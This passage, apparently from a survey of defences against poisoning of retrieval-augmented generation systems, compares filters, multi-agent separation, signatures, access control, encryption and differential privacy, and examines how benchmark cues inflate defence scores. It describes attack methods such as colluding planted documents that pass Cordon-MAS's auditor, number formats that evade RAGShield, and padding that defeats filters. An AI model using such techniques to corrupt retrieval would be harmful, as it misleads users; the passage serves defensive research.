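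*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares documents by their effect on a second language model, called a surrogate encoder. The encoder reads the question alone and then with each document. For each document, RAGSentinel records the resulting shift in the encoder's internal state, which is a long vector. It keeps the dimensions that respond most, shortens unusually long shifts, and subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the topic the documents share. The remainder is the document's residual.

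RAGSentinel then finds the geometric median of the residuals, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A minority of outliers can't move this point arbitrarily far. Each document's score combines its distance from the median with its average distance from its nearest neighbours. RAGSentinel discards the documents with high scores and gives the model at most half of the list, or five documents out of ten.

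The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Planted documents are fewer than half of those retrieved.
- The honest residuals lie close together, and their average isn't zero.
- Every planted residual differs in direction from every honest one by at least a fixed amount.

If the gap between planted and honest documents is also large enough compared with the spread of the honest ones, the selected set contains no planted document. This guarantee is deterministic. The proof shows that the median stays near the average of the honest documents, so honest documents score low. A planted document scores high because it is far from the median and there are too few other planted documents to fill its neighbourhood.

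One of the exact conditions is very strict. With one planted document among ten, the length of the honest average must be more than 1.25 times the largest distance between any two honest residuals. RAGSentinel subtracts the overall average, so the ten residuals add up to zero and the honest average is a ninth as long as the planted residual. The condition therefore fails if any two honest residuals are further apart than about an eleventh of the planted residual's length. Honest web pages probably seldom agree that closely, since they differ in subject and detail even when they support the same answer.

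The experiments suggest that RAGSentinel still works when this condition fails. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, it reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 40% to 4%, with one planted document among ten. The theorem therefore probably explains few of RAGSentinel's successes. Quan and colleagues say that the assumption about planted documents describes the cases in which they expect the filter to succeed, not every false document. The filter can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS MARCO.

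Quan and colleagues built three attacks against their own filter. One makes the planted document's residual resemble the median, another keeps its shift short enough to avoid trimming, and the third hides its effect in dimensions that the filter ignores. The attack success rate on HotpotQA rose only from 8% to at most 11%. The attacker knew the algorithm but had no access to the encoder, and could therefore only approximate the quantities that the filter measures. The default encoder, BGE-M3, is public, so the only secret is which encoder the system uses. A defender can change encoders easily, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires of a secret, but an attacker could try the popular ones in turn. Attacks on image detectors often worked when the attacker had only a substitute for the real detector. Quan and colleagues leave open what happens when an attacker can query the encoder.

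The following table compares the four systems. The budgets are those in the proofs, which are sometimes smaller than those in the experiments.

| System | What the proof covers | Attacker's budget | Assumptions about clean documents | Type of guarantee | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityRAG | The selected set contains no planted document | A fifth of the relevant documents, or just under half with a perfect NLI model | The NLI model rarely sees contradictions between them | Probabilistic, with independent errors | Ambiguous answers |
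| RADAR | The cut has the lowest possible cost | None, as the proof doesn't limit an attacker | None | Deterministic, about the optimisation only | Ambiguous answers |
| PRA-RAG | The selected embedding moves by a limited angle | More than half of the subsets must be clean, so one text in eight by default | None for the limit, but a separate cluster if the selected subset is to be clean | Deterministic with all subsets, an estimate with sampling | None reported |
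| RAGSentinel | The selected set contains no planted document | Fewer than half of the documents | A tight cluster in the encoder's space, well away from planted documents | Deterministic if the conditions hold | Three attacks, without access to the encoder |

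## The case for security by design

The filters in ReliabilityRAG and RAGSentinel work only if planted documents differ measurably from honest ones, and the attacker, who writes the planted documents, can try to remove that difference. Security by design tries to avoid this dependence by preventing a text from influencing the decision it might corrupt, so the system doesn't have to judge whether the text is malicious. For example, if a search never covers the salary files, no question can extract their contents.

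Security engineers call this information-flow control. In taint tracking, a common technique, a system marks data from an untrusted source and everything it computes from that data. A strict system never lets marked data affect a protected decision. RAG can't be that strict about false documents, because its purpose is to let documents affect answers. Some component has to decide whether a marked item is trustworthy enough to use, and attackers will target that component. A design's value therefore depends on which property its structure guarantees and which components must still work correctly.

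### An answering model that never reads the documents

*Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) first tested whether instructions alone could protect a model, by telling it to check the retrieved documents for contradictions and ignore suspicious information. On two datasets, this reduced the ASR only from 34% to 24%. The paper reports that the model endorsed false claims even after noting in its written reasoning that the documents contained contradictions. A two-step version, in which the model first decided whether the documents were dangerous and ignored them if so, reduced the ASR to 10%.

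They explain this by arguing that a language model can't inspect a text without the text affecting its internal state, so no instruction can guarantee that the text has no effect. They call this an informal argument, not a theorem. An effect on the internal state also doesn't necessarily change the model's answer.

Cordon-MAS therefore keeps the documents away from the model that answers. It divides the work among four agents, each a language model with its own instructions and inputs:

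1. The Extractor reads the retrieved documents and writes each relevant assertion on a "claim card". "Research demonstrates Coltsfoot supports sleep" becomes an entity (Coltsfoot), a relation (supports) and an object (sleep), with a note of the source.
2. The Auditor compares cards from different documents and gives each one a risk score.
3. The Gate reads the cards that passed and decides whether they are enough to answer the question.
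4. The Synthesizer writes the answer from the approved cards.

Ordinary software enforces the separation by passing on cards instead of documents, and an engineer can verify it by logging what each agent receives. The separation rules out attacks that work only if the answering model reads the attacker's full text, such as those that rely on a persuasive style or a long passage of instructions. Mohanty and colleagues describe this as removing a class of attack by construction. RobustRAG's isolate-then-aggregate method, by contrast, lets the model read every passage and limits only how much each one can influence the answer.

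But the attacker's words can still get through in small pieces. The Extractor's prompt tells it to copy factual assertions word for word where possible, and each card has a field for the text of the claim. The Extractor is a language model that reads the attacker's documents, so a document that misleads it could make it write almost anything on a card. A stricter design might allow only numbers, dates and words from a fixed list, but the system then couldn't answer many ordinary questions.

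### How a false claim passes the audit

The Auditor is meant to catch claims that have little support but a large effect on the answer. For each claim it computes

R = I × (1 − S).

S is the share of other documents' claims about the same entity that agree with this one. I measures how much the answer changes when the system removes the claim. The Auditor rejects a claim if R is above 0.65 and certifies it if R is at most 0.45. It does neither for claims in between, and the Synthesizer doesn't receive them.

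Suppose five documents each make one claim about who heads OpenAI. Four name Sam Altman, and a planted one names Tim Cook. No other document supports the Cook claim, so if its influence I is 0.9, its R is also 0.9 and the Auditor rejects it. Each Altman claim agrees with three of the other four claims, so its R is at most 0.25 and the Auditor certifies it. If the attacker instead plants four of the five documents, the Auditor certifies the Cook claims however much they affect the answer, and rejects the only true claim if its influence is above 0.65.

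The rule for deciding whether two claims agree may also favour the attacker, who can use identical wording in every planted document, while honest authors writing independently may word the same fact differently. The entities must match, the relations must be the same or belong to the same one of five synonym groups, and the objects must share more than half of their distinct words. "Altman" and "Sam Altman" share exactly half, so two claims with these objects don't count as agreeing.

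Yu and colleagues tested three attacks designed to defeat Cordon-MAS. One imitated the form of legitimate claims, and another added contradictory evidence to confuse the Gate. The third, which was the most effective, used several documents that supported the same false claim. It bypassed the audit 70.3% of the time and the whole pipeline 63.3%. The 70.3% figure applies to this Auditor, not to multi-agent audits in general. It also isn't an attack success rate, because a false claim that passes the audit may still not appear in the answer.

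Yu and colleagues report ASRs for this attack of 8% on SciFact (a set of scientific claims) and 10% on Natural Questions. But they calculated these by scaling the bypass rates, using results from an ordinary attack, without judging the actual answers. Such low rates are hard to reconcile with the 63.3%, since the Synthesizer is instructed to rely on certified claims.

They did judge the answers in a test with a version of CorruptRAG that presents the false claim as a correction of an earlier view. With five such documents per question on SciFact, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against an undefended system and 60% of the time against Cordon-MAS with its original Auditor. So the design gave almost no protection when the planted documents agreed with each other. Yu and colleagues then had the Auditor also use the model's own knowledge to judge whether each claim was plausible, and the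 attack's success rate fell to 26%. Like TrustRAG's second stage, this check is probably little help on subjects the model doesn't know.

### How much the separation contributes

In the main experiment, Cordon-MAS had an ASR of 2.1% over 241 questions from five datasets, compared with 27.5% for the undefended system and 14.3% for RobustRAG. In a new sample of 100 SciFact questions, however, the ASR was 47% with the original Auditor and 27% with the improved one, compared with 65% for the undefended system. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the new sample having more questions with groups of planted documents that agreed, and they consider this larger sample more reliable for SciFact. It is also unclear how many documents the attacker planted per question. The paper describes the standard attack as planting one, but it counts 238 retrieved planted documents for SciFact, which would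 be nearly five for each of the 50 questions.

Yu and colleagues also removed one component at a time. Without the Auditor, the average ASR was 41%, compared with 6% for the full system in the same experiment. The Synthesizer still never read a document, but the ASR was higher than the undefended system's 27.5% in the main experiment. This gives no sign that separation alone protects against false claims, although the samples are too small and the undefended figures vary too much between experiments to show that separation makes a system less safe. Most of the protection seems to come from the Auditor and the Gate, both of which judge content.

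They argue that the architecture provides the protection because the attack success rate stayed between 0% and 6% with three different language models. But the three models could also be similarly good at auditing, or similarly bad, since models that read the same planted evidence can agree on a false answer.

Cordon-MAS also refuses many questions. Without an attack, it answered 60% of questions on average, but only 40% on HotpotQA. Answers there often depend on facts from several documents, and the Extractor handles each document separately. On the three datasets where Yu and colleagues checked its answers, 78% to 86% were correct. They estimate that it answers about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% for the undefended system. Where the undefended system gives wrong answers, Cordon-MAS often refuses, which may be preferable for medical or tax advice. Cordon-MAS takes 2.2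 times as long per question and costs 2.8 times as much.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that if the attacker controls enough sources, no comparison within the store can distinguish collusion from real agreement. They suggest using evidence from outside the documents, such as who published them.

### Signed documents and registered numbers

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) uses this kind of evidence to defend government systems that answer questions about taxes and benefits. (It is unrelated to TriShieldRAG, the layered defence by Mohanty and colleagues.) A document can enter the store only with a valid digital signature. The publisher computes the signature from the text with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed exactly that text.

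An outsider therefore can't add a document or alter a signed one without stealing a key, breaking the signature scheme or finding a fault in the check. This defence blocks the attacker that most poisoning papers assume, who can write to the store but has no special credentials. It works only if the operator can list the authorised publishers, which a tax agency can do but an operator searching the open web can't.

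A signature shows who approved a text but not whether the text is true. In Patil's short proof, an insider with a valid key changes a number and signs the new version. The system accepts it, so the attack succeeds as often as it would without the signature check. Filters that compare embeddings are also likely to miss the change. When Patil raised a standard tax deduction by $50,000, the old and new passages had a cosine similarity of 0.9998.

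RAGShield therefore also checks the numbers. It uses fixed text patterns to find amounts and percentages, works out what each one refers to, and records each figure in a registry with its source. If three sources give a deduction of $15,000 and a new document gives $15,500, RAGShield flags the new figure. It also keeps a calendar of official changes. New tax values, for example, normally take effect on 1 January, so a change in June is suspicious.

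Patil tested RAGShield against three kinds of insider attack on text from the IRS, the US tax authority. One changed amounts by $100 to $1,000, another by a single dollar, and the third used values resembling those of an earlier year. RAGShield flagged all 430 altered figures, while a filter that compared embeddings missed 82%.

The 430 attacks used only the 86 kinds of figure, out of 199 in the registry, that appeared in at least two source passages, so each altered figure conflicted with another passage. An insider could instead alter a figure that appears only once. The test for false alarms is also weak. RAGShield raised none on 100 ordinary Wikipedia passages, but these contained no government figures for it to check.

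Patil then assumed an attacker who knows how RAGShield works. Three of seven evasion strategies succeeded every time and the other four never did, so 43 of 139 attempts (31%) got through. All 43 contained the number in a form that the patterns don't match. Patil argues that a language model is also less likely to repeat numbers in such forms, but doesn't measure this. A model that understands ordinary abbreviations would probably still repeat some of them.

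These evasions also show the limits of a theorem in the paper. If the extractor finds a share r of altered figures, a share p of what it extracts is correct, and k independent sources are available, then the probability of detection is at least

r × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ).

Patil measured r as 100% and p as 83.3% on ordinary text, which guarantees a detection probability of at least 99.5% with three sources. But the attacker chooses how to write the number, and if the patterns always miss that form, r and the guaranteed probability of detection are both zero.

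### Keeping documents from the wrong reader

The system can be stricter about confidentiality, because a document that a user may not read doesn't need to affect that user's answers. Access control can therefore exclude such documents before retrieval. In *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Zhou and colleagues, the system verifies the user's identity, combines that user's private documents with the public ones, and searches only this collection. Someone who fails the identity check can search only the public documents.

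Let S(u) be the documents that user u may read. If the system uses only the question and S(u), changing any other document can't change the answer. This holds for any number of questions, even if the user chooses each one after studying the earlier answers. It also holds for any language model, because the model never receives the other documents.

Filtering after retrieval is weaker than filtering before it. If the system retrieves five documents from the whole store and then removes two that the user isn't allowed to read, the user may notice that the answer draws on only three sources and infer that restricted documents on the subject exist. Telling the model to keep certain documents secret is weaker still, because they are already in its context.

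Even access control before retrieval depends on correct permissions and a secure login. It can also fail through anything users share, such as saved answers or word statistics computed over everyone's documents. In their survey, Liu and colleagues found that adaptive attackers recovered protected information in 4% of the papers that measure whether a system blocks access, and in 38% of those that measure whether it copies protected text. The first group includes systems that merely refuse to answer, and the researchers may not have attacked the two groups equally hard.

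Encryption protects documents from someone who steals the database or runs the server. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists homomorphic encryption among the ways to protect retrieval. This kind of encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so the server can compare a question with documents it can't read.

Embeddings need protection as well as text, because attackers can train a model to reconstruct the original text from them. Liu and colleagues report that Ye and others (2025) encrypted embeddings with a method that preserves the distances between them. This reduced the overlap in wording between the reconstructed and original text from 83 to 12 out of 100, as measured by BLEU.

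Li and others (2026) showed that a server could also reconstruct some of the links between documents by watching which entries a search visited. Hiding the search path reduced the share of links it recovered from 18% to 7%. None of these protections stops the language model from quoting a retrieved passage to the user, as Liu and colleagues point out.

### What an encryption proof covers

In 2006, Curtmola and others distinguished two definitions of security for encrypted search, non-adaptive and adaptive, using "adaptive" in its cryptographic sense. A proof under the non-adaptive definition covers only attackers who choose all their queries in advance. The adaptive definition lets the attacker choose each query after seeing the results of earlier ones, for example by searching for a company whose name appeared in a search for mergers.

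Zhou and colleagues' confidentiality proof covers neither case, because the attacker in the proof sees only what is in storage and never sees a search. Their system decrypts a user's documents before searching them, and the proof assumes that keys and intermediate results stay inside trusted hardware, an isolated part of the processor.

The proof establishes IND-CPA security, which means that an attacker who submits two texts and receives an encrypted version of one can't tell which it is with a meaningfully better chance than guessing. In the standard version of this test, the attacker may choose further texts to encrypt after seeing earlier results. The test therefore covers attackers who adapt their choice of texts, but not those who adapt their searches. The proof shows that anyone who could tell the texts apart in this test could also break AES-CBC, a standard encryption method.

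They also give each entry its own key and store the next entry's key inside it. Someone who steals one key can't work out the earlier ones but can open every later entry, so stealing the first key exposes all of that user's private documents.

IND-CPA security holds for any two texts, true or false. Suppose a user's private store contains a planted document that names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. Encryption hides the document from a thief, but decryption gives the language model exactly what the attacker wrote. The model receives the same documents as it would without encryption, so its answers and the ASR don't change.

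Zhou and colleagues use an HMAC, a code computed from the text and a secret key, to protect public documents from later changes. If someone alters a document in storage, the code no longer matches and the system rejects it. But if the administrator accepted a false document, its code is valid. RAGShield's signatures have the same limit.

### A privacy budget

Sometimes users may search a collection but should not learn whether it contains a particular document, such as one patient's record. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find this out from the answers, for instance by asking the system to fill in words missing from the record. Differential privacy limits what the answers can reveal. Pallerla, Bhukya and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Defense Orchestration for RAG*, give the standard definition. A randomised mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two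 stores D and D⁻ that differ in one document and any set O of outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D⁻) ∈ O] + δ.

A small ε means that one document can hardly change the probability of any output, and δ allows for a small chance that this guarantee fails. RAG systems usually apply differential privacy by adding random noise to the similarity scores before choosing the top-k documents.

Suppose δ is 0 and ε is 0.1 for each query. One reply can then be at most e^0.1, or about 1.11, times as likely with the document as without it. An attacker who starts out 50% confident that the document is in the store can become at most 52.5% confident. But these factors multiply over several queries, so the values of ε add up. This rule is called basic composition. After 100 queries,

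100 × 0.1 = 10.

The limit is now e^10, or about 22,000, and the attacker's confidence could in principle exceed 99.99%. A real attacker may learn much less, but the guarantee no longer rules out that level of confidence. To keep the total ε at 1, the system could answer only ten such queries, or add enough noise to reduce ε to 0.01 for each of the 100.

Basic composition also holds when the attacker chooses each query after seeing earlier replies, as long as each reply meets the limit with fresh noise. The guarantee here therefore covers an attacker who is adaptive in the cryptographic sense, but it doesn't cover unlimited queries, and Pallerla and colleagues assume an attacker who can send a practically unlimited number. The system would have to stop answering at some point, and the attacker could open more accounts unless the system counts queries across all of them.

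Unlike encryption, differential privacy can limit the effect of a false document. If the guarantee covers the final answer and ε is 0.1, one planted document can raise the probability of the attacker's answer by a factor of at most 1.11, and five can raise it by a factor of at most 1.65. But the same limit applies to honest documents. Suppose only one document contains the answer to a question, and the system would answer correctly 10% of the time without it. Adding that document can raise the rate to at most about 11%. The method therefore suits questions that many documents can answer.

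Adding noise to the ranking alone doesn't give this guarantee for the final answer. Suppose a sentence appears in only one document, and the model would never produce it otherwise. Without the document, the probability of that output is zero, so the definition allows a probability of at most δ with it. If the system retrieves the document with probability greater than δ and the model then quotes the sentence, the guarantee fails.

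Pallerla and colleagues combined noisy retrieval with TrustRAG's clustering and a filter based on the model's attention. When all three ran on every query, contextual recall, which reflects how much of the needed information the system retrieves, fell by 41% to 46%, though they don't attribute this loss to differential privacy alone. They propose a controller that looks for signs of an attack and switches on only the defences a query seems to need. In their tests, this eliminated the leakage they measured and recovered much of the lost recall. But when the controller switches the noise off, differential privacy no longer protects that reply, so security again depends on recognising an attacker, which security by design was meant to make unnecessary.

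### Testing the trusted parts

Each guarantee depends on certain parts working correctly, so adaptive testers should attack those parts. A published attack such as PoisonedRAG would be a poor test of most of these designs, because it was built to influence retrieval and an ordinary generator.

| Design | What it guarantees if the trusted parts work | Trusted parts | What to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
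| Cordon-MAS | The answering model receives only approved cards | Extractor, Auditor, Gate | Whether false claims or instructions can reach the cards |
| Signed documents | Only key holders can add or change documents | Keys, signers, signature check | Stolen keys and false text from a valid signer |
| Access control before retrieval | Forbidden documents can't affect a user's answers | Login, permissions, shared components | Wrong permissions and differences in replies or response times |
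| Encrypted storage | A thief can't read the stored text | Keys, cipher, trusted hardware | Key handling and what the search reveals |
| Differential privacy | One document has a limited effect on the output | Noise, query counter | Many queries from several accounts |

The implementation needs testing too, because a proof covers a mathematical description, which the code may not match. The description can also lack a protection that the proof doesn't cover. In Zhou and colleagues' decryption algorithm for private documents, the system compares a hash (a short fingerprint) of the key with a stored value. This detects a wrong key but not a change to the encrypted text, which AES-CBC doesn't detect on its own either. A tester should therefore alter some stored data and check whether the system detects the change before the language model reads the result.

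## Do scores on known attacks measure the defence or the benchmark?

PoisonedRAG's black-box documents begin with the target question, while ordinary documents rarely contain a user's question word for word. A filter can therefore score well against PoisonedRAG by detecting the question, even if it does not detect the false claim. Kumar and Sahaym checked how many published evaluations have this problem, then removed the question to see which filters still worked.

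### Cues in the test documents

PoisonedRAG's released files contain only the false text, and the released code puts the question in front of that text when it inserts a document. Two research groups can therefore both report testing against PoisonedRAG but use different documents, if one ran the code and the other loaded the files.

Kumar and Sahaym describe a set of poisoned documents with two numbers that can be computed without running a defence. Containment is the share of poisoned documents that include their target question word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Length overlap is the share whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean documents. Documents inserted by PoisonedRAG's code have a containment of 1.00. In a medical collection that Kumar and Sahaym built, the length overlap was 0.00, because the poisoned documents had about 42 words and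 nearly all the clean ones were longer. A filter could therefore separate the two groups by counting words.

They then surveyed 21 published evaluations of RAG defences. Eight, including those of TrustRAG and RAGDefender and the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, verifiably used poisoned documents that contained the question. Zhou and colleagues' paper on TrustRAG describes documents without the question as the default, but Kumar and Sahaym found no such option in the released attack code. In five other evaluations, repeated text or an unusual length marked the poisoned documents instead. For a detector called D-SCAN, the planted passages had 119 to 162 words and the clean ones exactly 100, so word count alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.999. Two evaluations used documents without the question, and too little was published about the other six to tell. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive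 rate at the threshold the defence used.

The survey doesn't show that these defences rely on the cues. A filter might recognise the false claim and ignore the question placed before it. But if every planted document contains the question and no clean document does, the test can't distinguish a filter that recognises false claims from one that only looks for the question.

### Removing the question

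To separate the two, Kumar and Sahaym took PoisonedRAG's passages for Natural Questions and deleted only the question from each. They planted five passages per question in a store of about 24,000 documents, retrieved ten documents for each of 40 questions, and gave every filter the same documents. In a store of this size, deleting the question only slightly reduced the share of planted passages that were retrieved, from 99% to 93%.

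The best published content filter Kumar and Sahaym tested was RAGuard, from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025). It measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text, separately in different chunks of each document. It also flags documents that are unusually similar to the question, because an attacker has to make planted text resemble the question to get it retrieved. Kumar and Sahaym found no released code for RAGuard and wrote their own version. For comparison, they added a simple check that looks for the target question in each document and uses almost no other information.

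| Filter | Poison missed, with question | Poison missed, without question | Clean documents blocked, with / without question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for the question | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5% / 2.3% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% / 6.1% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 100% | 0.5% / 0.5% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9% / 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% / 11.7% |

RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and its miss rate quadrupled, when the passages no longer began with the question. Much of this is probably due to its similarity test, since a passage that begins with the question is bound to resemble it. The simple check can't tell true statements from false ones, yet it outperformed RAGuard when the question was present. A high score on these documents is therefore weak evidence that a filter detects false content.

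TrustRAG and RAGDefender depend much less on the question because they compare the retrieved passages with each other. Kumar and Sahaym confirmed this with the released code for both filters. When they gave TrustRAG's first stage five planted passages and five clean ones, it removed 99.6% of the planted passages when these included the question and 98.0% when they didn't. RAGDefender removed 88% with the question and 83% without it. But these filters benefit from another feature of PoisonedRAG, which plants five similar passages for each question. The passages remain similar when the question is deleted from them.

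Leaving out the question does make planted passages less likely to be retrieved in a more realistic setting. When Kumar and Sahaym let the retriever from the original experiments choose the top five passages, an average of 4.8 were planted ones when the attack included the question, but only 2.4 when it didn't. A filter that detects only copied questions can therefore make attacks less effective, but it wouldn't stop them, since the false claim alone still changed 69% of answers in Zou and colleagues' tests.

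The filters also removed a smaller share of the planted passages when there were fewer of them among the five retrieved. TrustRAG's removal rate fell from 99% to 85%, and RAGDefender's from 71% to 60%. TrustRAG's 99% is weak evidence that it can tell planted passages from genuine ones, because it had almost no genuine passages to keep. With the question included, all five retrieved passages were planted for 86 of the 100 questions, and TrustRAG removed all five for 84.

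Kumar and Sahaym's results for RAGuard depend on how faithfully they reproduced it. In an earlier draft, for example, their version of another filter, DRS, blocked 94.5% of clean medical documents because they had calibrated it on too few documents. After they corrected this, it blocked 3.5%. RAGuard's fall is too large to be due to chance, but a test with the original code might give different figures.

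### How a ranking can survive while the decision fails

AUROC depends only on how a filter ranks documents, so an attacker can get every planted document past the filter's threshold without changing the AUROC.

Suppose a filter blocks any document that scores above 0.5. Clean documents score between 0.05 and 0.1, and poisoned ones score 0.9, so the filter makes no mistakes. The attacker then edits the poisoned documents, and their scores fall to 0.3. They still score higher than every clean document, so the AUROC remains 1.0, but they are now below the threshold and the filter blocks none of them. The defender can fix this by lowering the threshold to 0.2. If the edit had brought the scores down to between 0.05 and 0.1, no threshold would separate the two groups. Kumar and Sahaym call the first case calibration collapse and the second signal collapse.

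They produced a calibration collapse with the short medical texts by padding each one to the length of a clean document. The padding was meaningless, made by shuffling the words in sentences from the clean collection. The false claims were unchanged, and 96% of the padded texts were still retrieved. A filter that they had trained themselves caught all of the original texts but missed 98.6% of the padded ones, although its AUROC was still 0.953. With a threshold that blocked 5% of clean documents, it would have missed 32.1% of the padded texts. A defender can set such a threshold from clean documents alone, before seeing the new attack, but has to accept the false positives.

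The trained filter failed because it had learned to classify short documents as poisoned, so it treated longer ones as safe. When Kumar and Sahaym removed document length from its features, it missed only 2.6% of the padded texts. When they matched the lengths and also removed the question, the full filter's AUROC fell to 0.503, about the same as guessing, and changing the threshold could no longer help.

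Padding also defeated TrustRAG's first stage, raising its miss rate from 0% to 82.7%, while the stage still blocked just over 1% of clean documents. The padding probably made the planted texts less similar to each other, and this stage relies on that similarity to detect them. TrustRAG keeps or removes documents without scoring them, so there is no AUROC to show whether a different threshold would have worked. RAGuard's threshold only partly explains its failure without the question. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 5%, it would still have missed 79.6% of the planted passages.

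The kind of padding matters too. RAGuard missed 51.9% of the medical texts when Kumar and Sahaym padded them with ordinary sentences, but none when they shuffled the padding's words. Fluent padding makes a document's words easier for a language model to predict on average, while shuffled padding makes them harder to predict. The misses were therefore caused by the padding's fluency rather than the document's length. Kumar and Sahaym reported a similar result for the perplexity filter prominence in an earlier draft, but withdrew it after running this check.

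A single edit also can't show how much a filter depends on cues in general. Removing the question raised the trained filter's miss rate by 1 percentage point on the medical documents but by 42 points on a collection of financial ones. Matching the lengths did the opposite, raising it by 98 points on the medical documents and 1 point on the financial ones. A researcher who tested only one edit on one collection could conclude that the filter was robust or that it was useless, depending on the combination.

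When the cue is very strong, a test also can't show whether a defender has chosen the filter's threshold well. The trained filter gives nearly every document a score close to 0 or 1, so almost any threshold leads to the same decisions. Kumar and Sahaym compared three ways of setting the threshold across 26 combinations of collection and attack, and in 12 of them all three led to the same decision on every document.

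Containment and length overlap are rough guides. They predicted which of the four collections would produce near-perfect scores, but four is a small sample, and Kumar and Sahaym treat the result as a hypothesis. For individual combinations of collection, attack and filter, they predicted the wrong direction in 40 of 90 cases. Kumar and Sahaym also used templates to write the poisoned texts for three of the collections, which may make those texts easier to detect than an attacker's own writing. So a containment of 1.00 is a good reason to run more tests, but it doesn't show that a particular filter will fail.

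### False alarms when poison is rare

A defence can also achieve a low miss rate by blocking almost everything. On the financial documents, TrustRAG's first stage missed 0.9% of the planted texts but blocked 66.5% of the clean ones. Readers of the 12 evaluations that don't report a false-positive rate can't rule out that those defences also block many clean texts.

Even a low false-positive rate can be a problem if poisoned documents are rare. Let π be the share of screened documents that are poisoned, d the share of poisoned documents that the filter detects, and f its false-positive rate. The share of blocked documents that are really poisoned is then

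πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose 1 document in 1,000 is poisoned, and a filter blocks 95% of poisoned documents and 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 documents, it blocks 95 of the 100 poisoned ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 blocked documents, or about 1.9%, are poisoned. In a test where half of the documents are poisoned, 95% of those the same filter blocks would be poisoned. In 2000, Axelsson described this base-rate problem for intrusion detection systems.

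If 1 in 1,000 documents is poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of the blocked documents to be poisoned. A rate that low is hard to measure with the small samples in these studies. Kumar and Sahaym set most of their thresholds using at most 200 clean documents, and one false positive among 200 is a rate of 0.5%.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens to blocked documents. If a person reviews each one, the operator in the example needs 5,090 reviews to find 95 planted documents. If the system drops them, the loss may be small when many documents can answer a question, but serious when only one can. The rate of 1 poisoned document in 1,000 is only an illustration. The share among the results may be far higher for a question that an attacker has chosen, but the filter also runs on all the questions that nobody is attacking.

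Some newer work reports both kinds of error. *GuardRAG* (2026) gives an average attack success rate of 0.8% on Natural Questions and 8.0% on MS MARCO under one set of attacks. It also reports that the filter removes at least 95% of poisoned documents on average and at most 10% of clean ones. If the filter's actual rates were 95% and 10%, and 1 document in 1,000 were poisoned, about 0.9% of the documents it removed would be poisoned. The defence may still be worth using, but an operator needs to know the share of clean documents it removes to decide.

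### What the attack success rate leaves out

Miss rates and false-positive rates describe documents, not the answers users see. The ASR does describe answers, but it can hide changes that a defence makes to them. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared four answers to every question, generated from clean and from poisoned documents, with and without the defence. This shows which attacks the defence prevented and which answers it made worse. A defence prevents an attack if the false answer appears only without the defence, and it introduces a false answer if that answer appears only with the defence.

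PoisonedRAG passages were planted for 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with Llama-3-8B as the main generator. On HotpotQA with one planted passage per question, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 of the 100 undefended outputs. TrustRAG prevented 20 of these cases but introduced 20 others, so the total was still 60. A version of RobustRAG's keyword method prevented 15 and introduced 15. With five planted passages per question, TrustRAG prevented 65 cases and introduced one, reducing the total from 96 to 32.

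These totals count outputs that contain the attacker's answer as a string. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 of the pairs that changed under TrustRAG in the one-passage test. They confirmed 16 of the 20 attacks that TrustRAG appeared to prevent, but only 6 of the 20 false answers it appeared to introduce. In the other 14, the output mentioned the false answer in order to question or reject it. TrustRAG therefore reduced the number of successful attacks by 10, although the string count did not change.

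They also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each output endorsed the attacker's answer. The table gives the results out of 100 questions, with one planted passage. The last row shows the results for a simple instruction to the generator to be careful with unreliable evidence.

| Defence | HotpotQA, answer appears | HotpotQA, answer endorsed | Natural Questions, answer appears | Natural Questions, answer endorsed |
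|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| Keyword method | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |
| Instruction to be careful | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |

On HotpotQA, TrustRAG looks useless by the string count but is clearly the best by endorsement. On Natural Questions, the keyword method is slightly ahead by the string count, but TrustRAG is well ahead by endorsement. The instruction to be careful made the attack more successful by both measures.

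Dahal and Xiong checked the judge by labelling a sample of 100 outputs by hand, without knowing which defence had produced them. The judge gave a definite answer about endorsement in 69 cases and agreed with them in 64 of those, but it was uncertain about another 26. This uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion for TrustRAG on HotpotQA. The judge was uncertain about 10 outputs there, but even if all 10 endorsed the false answer, the total number endorsing it would be 21, well below the 35 without a defence.

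Comparing results on clean and poisoned documents can also mislead. One natural measure of a defence is how much it reduces the increase in false answers that poisoning causes. On HotpotQA with no defence, the attacker's answer appeared in 17 outputs when the documents were clean, perhaps because some questions already mention it as an option. With one planted passage this rose to 60, an increase of 43. With TrustRAG, it rose from 29 to 60, an increase of 31. TrustRAG left the count under attack unchanged, and the increase was smaller only because 12 more outputs contained the attacker's answer when the documents were clean. Dahal and Xiong therefore recommend reporting this measure only alongside the separate counts.

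Fewer endorsements don't necessarily mean more correct answers either. Dahal and Xiong tried to check this with 200 clean questions from each dataset, but TrustRAG's outputs were long, with a median of about 170 words. The judge couldn't decide whether the answer was correct for 147 of the 200 HotpotQA questions and 139 of the 200 Natural Questions questions. It is therefore still unclear whether TrustRAG preserves answer quality in this set-up.

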